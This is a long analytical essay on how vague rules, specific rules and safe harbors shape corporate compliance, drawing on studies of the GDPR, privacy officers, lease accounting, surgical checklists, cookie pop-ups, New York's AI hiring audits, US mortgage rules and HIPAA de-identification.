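In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed about 650 German app developers. Asked about the difficulties of complying with privacy law, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. About one in seven had removed an app, sometimes only temporarily, and one in eleven had held back an app that was ready to launch. One respondent deleted several small apps to reduce risk, "because of the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

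So uncertainty did drive out some apps, though developers complained of paperwork more than twice as often as of not knowing the details. The 36% who complained of not knowing the details may include some who hadn't read the law, so the figure may overstate the problem of vague wording. Developers had hardly discussed the GDPR on their online forums before early 2018, nearly two years after the EU adopted it. On the other hand, the survey mostly reached developers who had stayed in business, so it may have missed those who found the law most confusing.

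### One law, many regulators

Each member state enforces the same GDPR text through its own regulator, so if websites in two countries react differently, the wording cannot be the reason. Johnson and colleagues used an older EU survey in which 4,835 people responsible for data in companies and other organisations said how strict their national regulator was. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the least strict.

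After the initial cuts in 2018, websites with strict regulators added back modestly fewer suppliers than websites with lax ones. Websites also used fewer suppliers in weeks when people searched for the GDPR more often, especially in countries with lax regulators. Johnson and colleagues suggest that companies expected enforcement when the law was in the news. They acknowledge that both measures are rough, and the survey used to measure regulators' strictness was ten years old.

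Suppose two publishers each have worldwide revenue of $1 billion, but one earns 5% of it in the EU and the other earns 90%. Both face a maximum fine of $40 million, which is 80% of the first publisher's EU revenue but less than 5% of the second's. The first has far more reason to be careful, although the law's wording is the same for both. Websites with a small share of EU visitors did cut about twice as many suppliers as those with a large share, and they also cut more than websites with no EU visitors.

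Johnson and colleagues think the design of the fines explains this. Vagueness could also have contributed, because a publisher with few European readers had the most reason to wonder whether it was "targeting" them.

Later events also suggest that fear of fines mattered a great deal. The average number of suppliers recovered within months of the law's start, although its text stayed the same and European regulators imposed no precedent-setting fines for websites' use of cookies until the end of 2020. Websites had already been adding suppliers for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues calculate that this earlier growth would explain about a fifth of the recovery. Websites may also have become more certain about the law by copying one another, without any help from a regulator.

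The French regulator then set a spring 2021 deadline for websites to follow its more detailed guidance on cookies. Websites dropped suppliers again, and concentration rose again, even though the regulator's demands were now clearer. The threat of fines grew at the same time, so clarity may still have had some benefit. But the episode does show that a company can respond to a clearer privacy rule by doing less with data, if the rule confirms that its existing practices are unlawful.

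### Privacy officers under vague law

Interviews with privacy officers suggest that vague law can make some companies try harder. Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan began by interviewing American chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. Their paper *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) described US privacy law as looking weak on paper. The country had no general privacy statute, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer regulator, relied largely on a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices.

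The officers nevertheless described privacy as a serious concern for senior managers, and gave two main legal reasons. The FTC could decide after the fact that a practice was unfair, so a company had to keep asking what its customers would object to, and could not consider its duty done once it had completed a form. State laws also required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and a company could lose customers after a public notice even if no regulator fined it.

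Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the research to Europe and published early results in *Privacy in Europe* (2013). Before the GDPR, many European companies had to register their databases with a regulator. In all, they conducted almost 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in five countries. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) found the strongest corporate privacy practices in the United States and Germany, which had more ambiguous laws. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to treat privacy as a compliance process and did less to build it into their business.

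This finding fits the model in which an insurer spends more on review when it does not know exactly how much the regulator will require. It also suggests that spending under a vague law is not always wasted. A company that keeps asking what could harm its customers may find problems that are not on any list of filing requirements.

There are several reasons not to conclude that regulators should keep privacy law vague:

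- The interviewees were leaders in their field, most of them at companies that could afford a privacy department. They also had reason to describe their own work as important. A hobby developer who deletes an app because of an unclear law would never appear in such a sample.
- The strength of a privacy department is not the same as the privacy of customers. The interviews show how much authority and attention the officers had, but they cannot show whether customers' data was safer.
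- The American system was only partly vague. A duty to notify people after a leak is a fairly specific rule, and it was one of the two pressures the officers named. Their accounts support a mixture of a broad duty, a precise duty to disclose failures and credible enforcement.
- The detailed European rules mostly concerned registration and paperwork. A rule can instead specify the protection itself, for example by requiring a company to delete claims photographs after three years. The interviews say little about whether companies would take that kind of rule less seriously.

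Germany further complicates the comparison. Mulligan and Bamberger stress in *The Modern Privacy Function* that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, even though the two countries regulated privacy very differently. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, and works councils, which represent employees, had a say in how employers used staff data. The five countries differ in so many respects that ambiguity is only one possible explanation for why privacy officers were so powerful in both Germany and the United States.

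The GDPR moved Europe closer to the American and German model. It ended the general duty to register databases, required many organisations to appoint data protection officers and introduced an EU-wide duty to report leaks. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, large companies' investment in privacy should have risen after 2018. This could have happened even as small developers abandoned their apps, because a large company can spread the cost of a privacy department over millions of customers.

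Research on AI suggests a similar effect inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, found that staff often win money for responsible AI work by pointing to regulation, including laws not yet in effect. This argument works particularly well in organisations that already have legal and compliance departments.

### Managers who read about AI regulation

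A randomised experiment is a better way to find out how regulation affects managers' plans, because the researchers decide who hears about it. For *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand US managers. They showed randomly chosen groups information about different AI regulations, then asked all the managers about ethical problems, budgets and plans. Managers expected to use AI in an average of about 3.4 business processes during the following year, on a scale from none to ten or more, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, an American think tank.

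Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency, but they also intended to adopt less AI. They wanted to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethics, and less on training employees to use AI or buying AI software. So the same information produced both the greater care that Bamberger and Mulligan reported and the reluctance that the GDPR studies suggest.

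Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that the information caused these answers. But the experiment did not compare vague and specific versions of the same duty, so it cannot show whether clearer wording would have made managers more willing to adopt AI. A manager might read a clear rule, realise for the first time that the company could be liable, and cut back. The managers were also only stating their intentions for one year, just after reading about regulation, and had nothing to lose by sounding cautious.

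*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a study published by the International Monetary Fund, found that when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, share prices did better at companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI. Investors apparently expected experience with EU regulation to be an advantage, much as large suppliers gained market share after the GDPR. Share prices reflect how investors expect a law to affect profits, so they are weak evidence of whether deployers found the proposal clear.

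According to official EU statistics for 2025, reported by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), 53.6% of firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave unclear legal consequences as a reason. Another reason, given by 52.7%, was concern about breaching data protection and privacy, and 70.3% said they lacked expertise. The 53.6% is weaker support for clearer rules than it may seem, because only 11.1% of firms with ten or more employees had considered AI without adopting it, so those citing unclear law were about 6% of the total. Firms could also give several reasons, and one that lacks expertise may find even a clear law confusing.

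Some of the confusion does come from the AI Act itself. In *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), which is based on interviews in large organisations, one interviewee said business staff struggled to tell whether a tool counted as AI under the Act, and called this "much more complex than GDPR". Clearer guidance on the definition could help companies work out whether they have a duty, which lighter paperwork would not do, and it would not change what the Act requires of anyone it covers.

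## When do specific rules lead to box-ticking?

Before the GDPR, French and Spanish companies worked under detailed privacy rules, and many treated privacy as a matter of filing the right forms. This kind of box-ticking is the usual objection to specific rules. It has happened in accounting, surgery, online consent and hiring, though specific rules have also worked well in some of these fields. Whether a rule leads to box-ticking depends mostly on what it specifies and whether anyone checks the result.

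### How paperwork replaces the purpose

Suppose a regulator wants car insurers to stop refusing valid claims. It cannot easily tell which refusals are wrong, so it requires a trained handler to review each one and record the review. The record is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure.

An insurer's AI tool refuses 1,000 claims a month, 50 of them wrongly. A handler who spends ten minutes on each file takes 167 hours and finds 40 of the mistakes, while one who spends twenty seconds takes less than six hours and finds two. Either way, the insurer's records show that it reviewed every refusal. If the insurer judges its claims manager by the records and the wage bill, the manager will prefer the faster handler. If a customer later sues, the insurer's lawyers will produce the records, and a judge with no time to reopen 1,000 files may accept them as proof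 of care.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman called this symbolic compliance and traced it through US employment law in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but doesn't define discrimination, so personnel managers and company lawyers decided what the law required in practice. Their job was to keep the employer out of court, so they came to treat the law as a duty to avoid lawsuits. They wrote policies, ran training, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other companies copied them. Some of these measures had substance, but a company could also appoint a diversity officer with no power or a panel that rejected every complaint. Judges at first only mentioned such measures, then weighed them as evidence, and in some cases came to treat their existence as enough to show that a company had not discriminated.

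The legal scholar Ari Waldman found much the same in privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and companies that sell compliance software. The GDPR requires "privacy by design" without explaining what that means in practice, but it clearly requires companies to keep records of how they use data. Software can produce a paper trail whether or not anyone has changed the product. Many of the privacy staff wanted to protect customers, but engineers often made the important decisions, and made them ad hoc. The interviews are good evidence of how symbolic compliance works, but they don't measure how common it is, or whether companies with tidy paperwork protect their customers less well than others.

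Edelman and Waldman both trace box-ticking to laws that combine a vague goal with a precise procedure, because the vagueness lets staff treat the procedure as the goal. Making the law vaguer would not fix this, and Waldman's remedies include clearer rules and more guidance. Paperwork can multiply even without a detailed rule. American banks, for example, file doubtful reports to protect themselves under a duty that the authorities deliberately left vague.

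### Leases that stop just short

Firms have arranged whole transactions around numerical thresholds in accounting rules. A company that borrows money to buy an aircraft has to show the debt on its balance sheet, where lenders and investors can see it. From the 1970s until 2019, American accounting rules let a company that leased the aircraft leave the obligation off, unless the lease was close enough to a purchase. Under two of the tests, a lease counted as a purchase if it lasted at least 75% of the aircraft's expected life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the aircraft's value after discounting later payments for interest.

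Suppose an airline leases a $100 million aircraft for 15 of its expected 25 years, which is 60% of its life. The rent is worth $85 million today. The leasing company also wants a guarantee that the aircraft will still fetch a certain price at the end, which adds $7 million. If the airline gives the guarantee itself, the total is 92% of the aircraft's price and the obligation goes on the balance sheet. If the airline pays an insurer to give the guarantee, the $7 million doesn't count, so the total is 85% and the obligation stays off the balance sheet. Either way, the airline flies the same aircraft for 15 years at nearly the same cost.

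In 2005, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, estimated that public companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in payments on leases that did not appear on their balance sheets. That total covers everything the tests left out, much of it ordinary short-term renting, so it overstates how much companies had deliberately structured to stay off the balance sheet.

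In 2002, the accounting researchers Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley published a survey of 253 auditors at one large firm, who described 515 attempts by clients' managers to manipulate reported profits. Managers tended to restructure transactions to fit the accounting rules when those were precise, and to stretch their judgements when the rules were vague. Auditors had the accounts adjusted in 44% of all attempts, and were less likely to demand a correction in either of these typical cases. Vague rules therefore changed how managers manipulated profits but didn't stop the manipulation. The survey relied on auditors' memories and missed any attempts they didn't notice.

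An experiment gives more support to vague rules. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to make reporting decisions under a more or less precise accounting rule. According to the economic consultancy Brattle's *How principles based accounting standards impact litigation* (2017), nearly 100 American executives considered hypothetical leases. Under the less precise rule, they were less likely to choose the treatment that flattered the company, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising because the usual argument for numerical tests is that they make companies' accounts comparable. Under the precise rule, a strong audit committee (the group of directors who oversee the accounts) made executives less likely to choose the flattering treatment.

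Published accounts are less encouraging. *The standard-setters' toolkit* found that leaving out numerical tests did not materially increase the number of leases that companies treated as purchases when Australia and the UK switched to international accounting rules. Accountants may have kept using 90% as a rule of thumb, which is how TheCityUK's cautious members feared banks would use the FCA's examples. The executives in the experiment also had no real loans or bonuses at stake.

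Incentives can reverse the experimental result. In *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, 135 people who prepare company accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, classified a lease under a precise or a less precise rule. When their incentives were tied to the company's long-term performance, they manipulated profits less under the precise rule.

Rule-makers ended most of the practice in 2019 by requiring companies to put almost every lease of more than a year on the balance sheet. Companies had been able to stay under the old 90% limit by paying only an insurance fee. The new rule also has a numerical limit, but an airline that stays under it has to return the aircraft after a year or negotiate again, which is a serious inconvenience.

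### The surgical checklist

Checklists are a good test of when box-ticking helps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body, and discuss what might go wrong.

A trial published in 2009 introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell by almost half, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. According to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, the UK and Canada then made surgical checklists mandatory.

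Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. A 2014 study led by David Urbach compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted one (109,341 patients) with three months afterwards (106,360 patients). It was the largest of the 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but deaths fell so little that the change could have been chance.

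South Carolina instead used a voluntary twelve-part programme, in which each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders to introduce the checklist (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). A later study compared the 14 hospitals that finished the programme with the state's 44 other hospitals.

| Hospitals | How they adopted the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
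|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | In a trial, with training | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | Under a duty to report use | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 14 hospitals in South Carolina | Through a voluntary twelve-part programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 other hospitals in South Carolina | Without finishing the programme | 3.50% | 3.71% |

The studies covered different mixes of patients and operations, so only the changes are comparable. In South Carolina, the gap between the two groups widened by 0.75 percentage points, about 22% of the first group's original death rate.

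One explanation is that Ontario measured completed forms, which are only a proxy for the checks themselves. A nurse can tick "team confirmed the site" while the surgeon is already scrubbing, and the hospital will report full compliance. Direct checks elsewhere show that practice can fall well short of the form. In Colorado, where hospitals had agreed on a common version of the checklist, observers found that compliance was poor and varied between surgical specialties. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations and had marked the site of surgery in only 20%. The South Carolina programme, by contrast, worked on the behaviour that the form was supposed to record.

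But Ontario's hospitals were also safer than most in the 2009 trial, which left less to improve, and three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits. The statistical margin around Urbach's estimate runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a useful benefit is still possible. The 2009 trial had no comparison group and probably overstates the effect. The South Carolina study had one, and death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but hospitals that complete a twelve-part voluntary programme may be improving in other ways too. The comparison also can't show whether compulsion did any harm in Ontario, because hospitals there had a duty without the training and no study tested the two together.

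### Consent pop-ups

The GDPR sets a broad standard for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", but it also expressly rules out pre-ticked boxes. Many websites buy their consent pop-ups from specialised suppliers.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined pop-ups from the five largest suppliers on 680 of the most visited websites in the UK. They checked three minimum conditions that software could test:

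- The visitor had to do something definite to consent, such as clicking a button.
- Refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything.
- The site could not tick optional boxes in advance.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for refusing everything, and about a third counted actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the page as consent. The researchers then showed different pop-ups to 40 volunteers in the United States as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample is small, but the result shows why a website might prefer an unlawful design.

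Most of these websites had a pop-up and little else, so they look like box-tickers. Yet 56.2% of them used pre-ticked boxes, which the law specifically forbids. These sites were disobeying a precise rule at a time when regulators rarely punished violations. The software did not prevent compliance, because four of the five suppliers had at least some customers whose pop-ups met all the conditions.

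*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, cites another inspection, in which 297 of 300 news sites used manipulative designs. Enforcement changed some designs, though. The French regulator fined Google €150 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. *Cookiescanner* (2023) connects this case to the hidden refusal buttons that researchers had found. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe in 2022.

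Even after websites added the button, many probably ignored visitors' choices. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues in Zurich tested 97,000 websites popular in the EU by clicking through their pop-ups and recording the cookies that followed. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably still collected data from those who did. This is box-ticking in the strict sense, since visitors can see that a site has the button but need a technical test to find out whether it works.

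### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains these duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

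Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to the interview stage. The auditor divides the lower selection rate, 40%, by the higher, 50%, to get an "impact ratio" of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate an employer for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

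Some tools score candidates instead of passing or rejecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it. The impact ratio is 48 divided by 52, or 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and six women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The audit would be correct, but readers would learn little from the published figure about who got an interview.

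For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for up to half an hour each, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. A tool is covered, for example, if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it decides. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. SHRM, a body for human resources managers, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless" and reports that the city narrowed its scope late in the drafting.

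The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The incentives explain why, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate or a federal regulator win a case worth much more than the fine for breaking the law. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and in the law's early months the agency acted only on complaints.

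New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 on the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency had a workbook for its reviews but had not used it. According to a comptroller's newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled most to find violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI.

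The agency accepted most of the recommendations and promised staff training, written procedures, interviews and demonstrations of tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm briefing from November, predicts more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work, backed by more money and staff. Tougher enforcement may produce more audits, but it will not fix the calculation, make it clearer to employers which tools count, or remove the risk that an honest audit becomes evidence against the employer.

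### When specific rules improve conduct

In *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015) report five studies in which specific rules led to ethical decisions more reliably than general ones did. Their explanation is moral rationalisation, or persuading yourself that what you want to do is acceptable. Suppose a supplier invites a buyer to a €300 dinner. If the company's rule is "do not accept inappropriate gifts", the buyer can decide that the dinner is ordinary friendliness. That is harder if the rule is "do not accept anything worth more than €50". The researchers ruled out two other explanations: that people feared punishment more under specific rules, and that people did not see how a general rule applied to their decision.

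This is a strong reply to the view that detail always weakens conscience, and it fits the lease experiment better than it first seems to. A specific rule removes excuses for crossing the line but provides one for stopping just short of it. The buyer who refuses the dinner might accept six gifts of €49. Individuals seldom plan their own behaviour like that, but large companies pay lawyers and accountants to do it.

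The finding therefore matters most for the rules that deployers give their own staff. If a hospital tells nurses to "handle patient data responsibly", a tired nurse could decide that pasting one set of notes into a public chatbot does no harm. A rule against pasting in any patient's notes leaves no room for that judgment. The nurse has no department looking for ways around the rule, and the rule bans the harmful act itself rather than requiring a form as a proxy for it.

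### Writing a rule that is hard to tick through

A regulator can use the same distinction. The best rule directly targets what matters, as a ban on pre-ticked boxes nearly does. If a rule has to use a proxy, the proxy should be hard to satisfy without serving the rule's purpose. The twelve-month limit on leases meets this standard, but the 90% test did not. The record of reviewed claims meets it only if somebody checks the reviews themselves.

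Checking the refusals themselves need not take long. The insurer still refuses 960 claims after the careful handler's review, ten of them wrongly, and 998 after the hurried handler's, 48 of them wrongly. If the regulator reopens 200 refusals chosen at random, it should find about two mistakes in the first case and about ten in the second. At ten minutes a file, the check takes about 33 hours, and the regulator does not need to know how long each review took. But the examiner has to do the job properly. New York's agency examined the same 32 companies as the comptroller's staff and missed nearly everything they found.

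A rule should define who has to comply as precisely as what they must do. Local Law 144 gives an exact formula for audits, but whether an employer is covered depends on its own private account of how recruiters use a score. The city could instead cover every tool that scores or ranks candidates, which would include some harmless software but leave employers little to interpret. It could also require employers to send audits to a public register, so that people could see when one was missing.

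The regulator should want insurers to sample their own refusals, but if it fines an insurer for each of the 48 mistakes it finds that way, other insurers will learn not to look. The regulator could waive the fine for mistakes that an insurer finds, reports and corrects, and keep it for mistakes that only the regulator finds. The checklist results suggest that training matters too. A claims handler who knows which kinds of refusal the AI tool tends to get wrong will find more mistakes in ten minutes than one who has only been told to read the file.

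Even a well-designed rule will miss some cases, as the review rule misses a customer whom the chatbot talks out of claiming. Regulators can deal with these cases by also keeping a broad duty in force, such as treating customers fairly. An insurer that games the review rule then still risks being found in breach of the broad duty. An insurer that follows the rule in good faith runs that risk too, because it cannot be sure that the regulator will consider compliance with the rule enough. Firms would like a promise that compliance will be enough, but a firm with that promise has less reason to look for harms that the rule missed.

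## What does a safe harbor change?

Under a safe harbor, a firm that meets certain conditions is treated as complying with the law, so cautious managers value this form of clarity most. Safe harbors also change what firms do, even when those firms could lawfully have done something else.

### How much review the insurer buys

When the lawyers for the car insurer in the earlier example estimate that "adequate" review costs £50,000 a year, with a standard deviation of £20,000, the insurer spends £73,500 and still has a 12% risk of the £100,000 penalty.

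Now the regulator announces that it will always treat £60,000 of review as adequate. An insurer that spends £59,000 still has about a one in three chance of a penalty, with an expected cost of £32,600. Spending another £1,000 removes that cost, and spending more than £60,000 gains nothing. So the insurer spends exactly £60,000, which is £13,500 less than it spent when the law was vague.

A safe harbor at £80,000 would have the opposite effect. The vague duty costs the insurer £85,500 on average, so it would raise its spending to £80,000 to qualify. It would ignore a safe harbor that cost more than £85,500.

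*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), by the University of Texas law professor Susan Morse, compares safe harbors with the opposite kind of rule. A safe harbor states what is surely legal and leaves everything else to the vague standard. A "sure shipwreck" instead states what is surely illegal and leaves the rest to the standard. For example, it might say that less than £30,000 of review is never adequate.

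The table shows what two insurers would do. The second insurer's lawyers are much less sure what the law requires (a standard deviation of £50,000), so under the vague duty alone the insurer gives up and spends nothing.

| Law | Insurer with some uncertainty | Insurer with great uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duty only | £73,500 | £0 |
| Vague duty, with a safe harbor at £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
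| Vague duty, with a safe harbor at £80,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Vague duty, with a sure shipwreck below £30,000 | £73,500 | £30,000 |

The safe harbor moves both insurers to the line, so the careful one reviews less and the careless one reviews more. The sure shipwreck moves only the careless insurer, which does just enough review to avoid certain illegality and still has a 66% chance of a penalty. A regulator worried about the worst firms might therefore prefer a sure shipwreck, because it doesn't change what careful firms do. A regulator that wants firms to stop guessing needs a safe harbor, but it has to know roughly how much review claimants need. If it sets the line too low, the careful insurer will review less than if the regulator had said nothing.

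### When people read the line as a limit

During eight years as a tax lawyer, Morse noticed that clients strained to fit within safe harbors they didn't need. A lobbyist who hears that the government won't question spending up to $10 on an official's food and drink will tend to spend $10, according to *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025), a University of Texas School of Law article on Morse's research.

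The lobbyist's caution harms nobody, but caution sometimes harms other people. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that it would not flag their special education numbers for audit if they kept the share at or below 8.5% of pupils. It did not forbid a higher share. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, a difference of roughly 150,000 children in a system of about five million pupils. These figures include no comparison state, so other causes may have contributed, but the share ended up almost exactly at the threshold. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

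Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that such harm is especially likely when an intermediary, like a school district or an employer, applies the safe harbor to other people. American employers who check a new worker's status through the government's E-Verify database escape penalties if the worker later proves ineligible. Some refuse anyone the database fails to confirm, including people whose names it misspells, because checking other documents takes time and training. Employers lose almost nothing by turning these workers away.

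An AI deployer is an intermediary of the same kind. For example, a safe harbor might protect insurers whose claims tool pays automatically when a customer sends photographs and a police report. It wouldn't permit or even suggest refusing claims that lack a police report, but a manager who wanted every claim to fall within the safe harbor might start requiring one each time. Customers whose local police don't attend minor accidents would then go unpaid.

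### The 43% line in American mortgages

The best evidence on how firms behave around a safe harbor comes from mortgages. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule implementing this requirement took effect in January 2014. Under the rule, lenders must make a "reasonable, good faith" judgement that the borrower can repay, which is a standard in the legal sense, and a borrower can sue a lender that made the judgement badly.

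The bureau paired the duty with a safe harbor for "qualified mortgages". To qualify, a loan could not have risky features such as interest-only payments, and the borrower's monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of income before tax. If a loan brought the debt payments of a household earning $20,000 a month to $8,700, it was $100 over the limit and did not qualify. A lender could still make that loan, but it would have to defend its judgement in court if the borrower sued.

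In *Regulating Household Leverage* (2019), DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon studied about 1.2 million home loans made between 2010 and 2015. They made use of the bureau's temporary exemption for loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. Because of this exemption, the 43% limit mattered mainly for "jumbo" loans, which are too large for those companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market.

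The researchers compared how interest rates changed on jumbo loans with debt-to-income ratios just above and just below 43%. Rates for the two groups had moved together before 2014. Afterwards, lenders charged 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more on loans above 43%, or about $1,700 to $2,600 over five years on an average affected loan. The increase began at exactly 43% and was about the same at every ratio above it, so it is hard to attribute to anything except the rule. Adding the exempt loans as a second comparison group barely changed the result.

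The effect on the number of loans was larger. The researchers estimated how jumbo loans would have been spread across debt ratios without the rule by adjusting the earlier pattern for changes among the exempt loans. The method gave accurate predictions when they tested it on years with no rule change. In 2014, about 15% of the jumbo loans that would have had debt ratios above 43% were not made. Another 20% were made at or just below that ratio, because borrowers took smaller loans or made larger down payments.

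Using earlier estimates of how borrowers respond to interest rates, DeFusco and colleagues calculate that the drop was about ten times larger than an extra 0.10 to 0.15 points of interest would explain, so lenders must have withdrawn. The withdrawal was sharpest among lenders that rely on brokers to collect a borrower's documents. An investor who buys such a loan bears the cost if the paperwork is bad but did not see it collected. The investor has to trust that paperwork when the loan is above 43%, whereas below that limit a defect in the lender's judgement no longer matters much.

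The legal risk that drove them away was small. The bureau had estimated average damages of almost $30,000 if a borrower sued within three years and over $50,000 if the borrower sued during a foreclosure, but it thought lawsuits unlikely. By January 2019, five years after the rule took effect, no borrower had brought one.

Among jumbo loans made between 2005 and 2008, the researchers found little sign that those with ratios above 43% had defaulted more than those just below. Among all mortgages, higher ratios were associated with more defaults. The researchers estimate that applying the limit to the whole market before the crisis would have cut the five-year default rate on loans from 2007 by about 0.2 percentage points, while as many as 24% of those loans defaulted.

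The study shows that lenders left a lawful activity because it was just outside the protected area, and that the position of the line had little connection to the harm. It doesn't show that the safe harbor itself reduced lending, because the safe harbor and the duty to check affordability arrived together, and the study compares them with a period that had neither. With the duty alone, every jumbo loan would have carried some risk of a lawsuit, and lenders might have withdrawn from loans below 43% as well. DeFusco and colleagues cite research which found that, even before 2014, some lenders cut back on high-ratio loans while they waited to learn where the bureau would draw the line.

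The bureau reached a similar view of its 43% limit on the debt ratio. *Ability to repay a mortgage*, by Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, reports that the bureau announced it would reconsider the ratio as a measure of ability to repay. In December 2020 it replaced the limit with a test based on the loan's price, which became mandatory in October 2022. Most loans now qualify if their annual rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for similar loans, and they get the full safe harbor if the gap is below 1.5 points. Lenders must still consider the borrower's debts, but there is no fixed limit.

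The price limit is still a cutoff, so lenders still have a reason to price loans just under it. But a lender that wants protection for a loan priced 1.6 percentage points above the benchmark can get it by charging the borrower less. Under the old test, it had to turn the borrower away or shrink the loan.

### Removing names from health records

American health privacy law lets an organisation de-identify patient records by meeting either a safe harbor or a standard. Hospitals and health insurers generally need a patient's permission to share identifiable records for purposes such as marketing. Once they de-identify a record, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy statute, no longer applies, and they may share or sell it.

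Under the first method, which regulators call Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, full-face photographs and every date more exact than a year. It must remove any location smaller than a state, although it can usually keep the first three digits of the postal code. It must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

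Under the second method, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data, considers who will receive it, concludes that the risk of identification is "very small", and records the analysis. The rule does not give a number for "very small" or require the expert to hold any particular qualification.

The choice affects what others can learn from the data. A researcher might want to know whether stroke patients admitted at weekends wait longer for a scan. Under the list, the hospital has to cut the admission date down to the year, so the researcher cannot find out. An expert might let the hospital keep the day of the week and hour of admission, and remove the postal code and exact age instead.

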